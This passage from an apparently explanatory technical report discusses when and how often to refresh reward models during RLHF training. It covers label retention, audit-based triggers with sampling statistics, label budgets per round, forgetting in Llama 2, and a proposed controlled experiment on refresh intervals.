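| newest only | original policy | 200, 100, 200, 100 |
| all | original policy | 200, 150, 150, 150 |
| newest only | latest policy, which is also the KL reference | 200, 200, 200, 200 |

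Keeping all the labels stops the oscillation, and continuing from the latest policy gives the ideal length. Wolf and colleagues found that continuing this way did worst in practice, but their policies had lost variety through long optimization. In this example, the spread of lengths never shrinks, so the policy can always change direction.

Real reward models are neural networks, which do not satisfy the curvature condition, so nobody can simply calculate the ratio for a language model. The result still suggests that a weak KL penalty can make refreshes less stable, because a small change in the reward model then causes large changes in the policy and the next batch of responses.

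*Stochastic Optimization for Performative Prediction* (Mendler-Dünner, Perdomo and colleagues, 2020) compares releasing a model after every small update with waiting until retraining is further along, and proves that both approaches can converge. Which is better depends on how strongly the model affects its own data, so the theory gives no general reason to prefer the shortest possible interval.

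### Refreshing when a measurement changes

A developer could refresh when a measurement suggests that the reward model has become unreliable, rather than at fixed intervals. Possible signals include disagreement between reward models, a large KL divergence, and a fall in accuracy on newly labelled responses. None of the projects in the table of schedules tested such a trigger against a fixed interval.

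Several papers used disagreement between reward models for decisions other than when to collect new labels. Christiano and colleagues chose clips on which their reward models disagreed, but this made performance worse in some tasks. Ibarz and colleagues found that this method did no better than choosing clips at random and slowed the reward model's updates. These results concern which clips to label, so disagreement might still help in deciding when to label. Nie and colleagues reconsider a new version when their two reward models disagree strongly about it, rather than ordering new labels.

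An audit with human labels would be the most direct trigger for a refresh. At the prices Dubois and colleagues paid in 2023, labelling 400 pairs of current responses would cost about $120. Suppose the reward model normally agrees with people 70% of the time, and the developer plans to refresh if agreement falls by at least 5 points from one audit to the next. The difference between two audits has a standard error of about 3.2 points, so about one audit in 16 would trigger a refresh even though nothing had changed. The developer would also miss a real fall of 5 points half the time. With 1,600 pairs per audit, false alarms would drop to less than 1%, but the developer would still miss a real fall of exactly 5 points half the time unless they lowered the threshold.

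Two people should label some of the pairs so the developer can tell whether the reward model is failing or the responses are just harder to compare.

A bad audit can trigger a pause in training within minutes, but new labels may take weeks to arrive. A practical compromise would be to order labels on a regular schedule and use the audits to decide when to pause. Training would then resume once the developer had refitted the reward model with the next batch of labels.

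### Whether more frequent refreshes are better

The strongest evidence for very frequent updates is the success of a Google DeepMind method that updated after every 64 labels. But the method also chose its pairs differently and used a modified training signal, so nobody knows how much of its advantage over offline training came from updating so often.

Two other experiments got better results with longer intervals. Ackermann and colleagues refitted their reward model without new labels and found that shorter stages gave worse results. This suggests that a refit can temporarily make training worse, for example by resetting the value network, and a faster schedule causes that setback more often. McKinney and colleagues' robots performed better with longer gaps between labels, but they also trained for longer in total. Neither experiment shows that people should label less often.

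The number of labels per round also matters. A developer with a budget of 12,000 labels could collect 3,000 in each of four rounds or 1,000 in each of twelve. In Gao and colleagues' experiments, reward models trained on fewer than about 2,000 labels were barely better than chance. If that threshold applied here and the developer used only the newest labels, the twelve-round schedule would produce a poor reward model every time. If the developer kept all the labels, only the first round would fall below the threshold, and later rounds would benefit from fresher data.

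Up to the third version of Llama 2's policy, Meta's researchers trained each version only on the best responses from the previous one. The third version was better overall but worse at some tasks, such as writing rhyming poems. They then added the best responses from all earlier versions and report that this considerably improved performance, but give no figures. The discarded data were responses selected by a reward model rather than human labels, but any schedule that discards old data carries the same risk. A skill can disappear from the training data sooner if such a schedule runs more often.

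Fast and slow schedules also tend to differ in whether they restart training. Anthropic trained a new policy in each weekly round, and Meta returned to the base model for each version of Llama 2. Cursor and the Atari researchers updated the same policy continuously, since restarting a large model's training every few hours would be impractical. A direct comparison between Meta's results and Cursor's would therefore mix the effect of the interval with the effect of restarting.

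A controlled test could give three copies of one policy 16,000 human labels each and the same amount of training. One copy would receive its labels in two rounds, another in four and the third in eight. Each copy would keep its old labels and continue training from its latest policy, and new labellers would compare the final responses. Repeating the experiment with restarts would show whether the best interval depends on where training begins. In both versions, researchers should save each policy just before every refresh, because a schedule that ends with a good policy may have produced much worse ones along the way.
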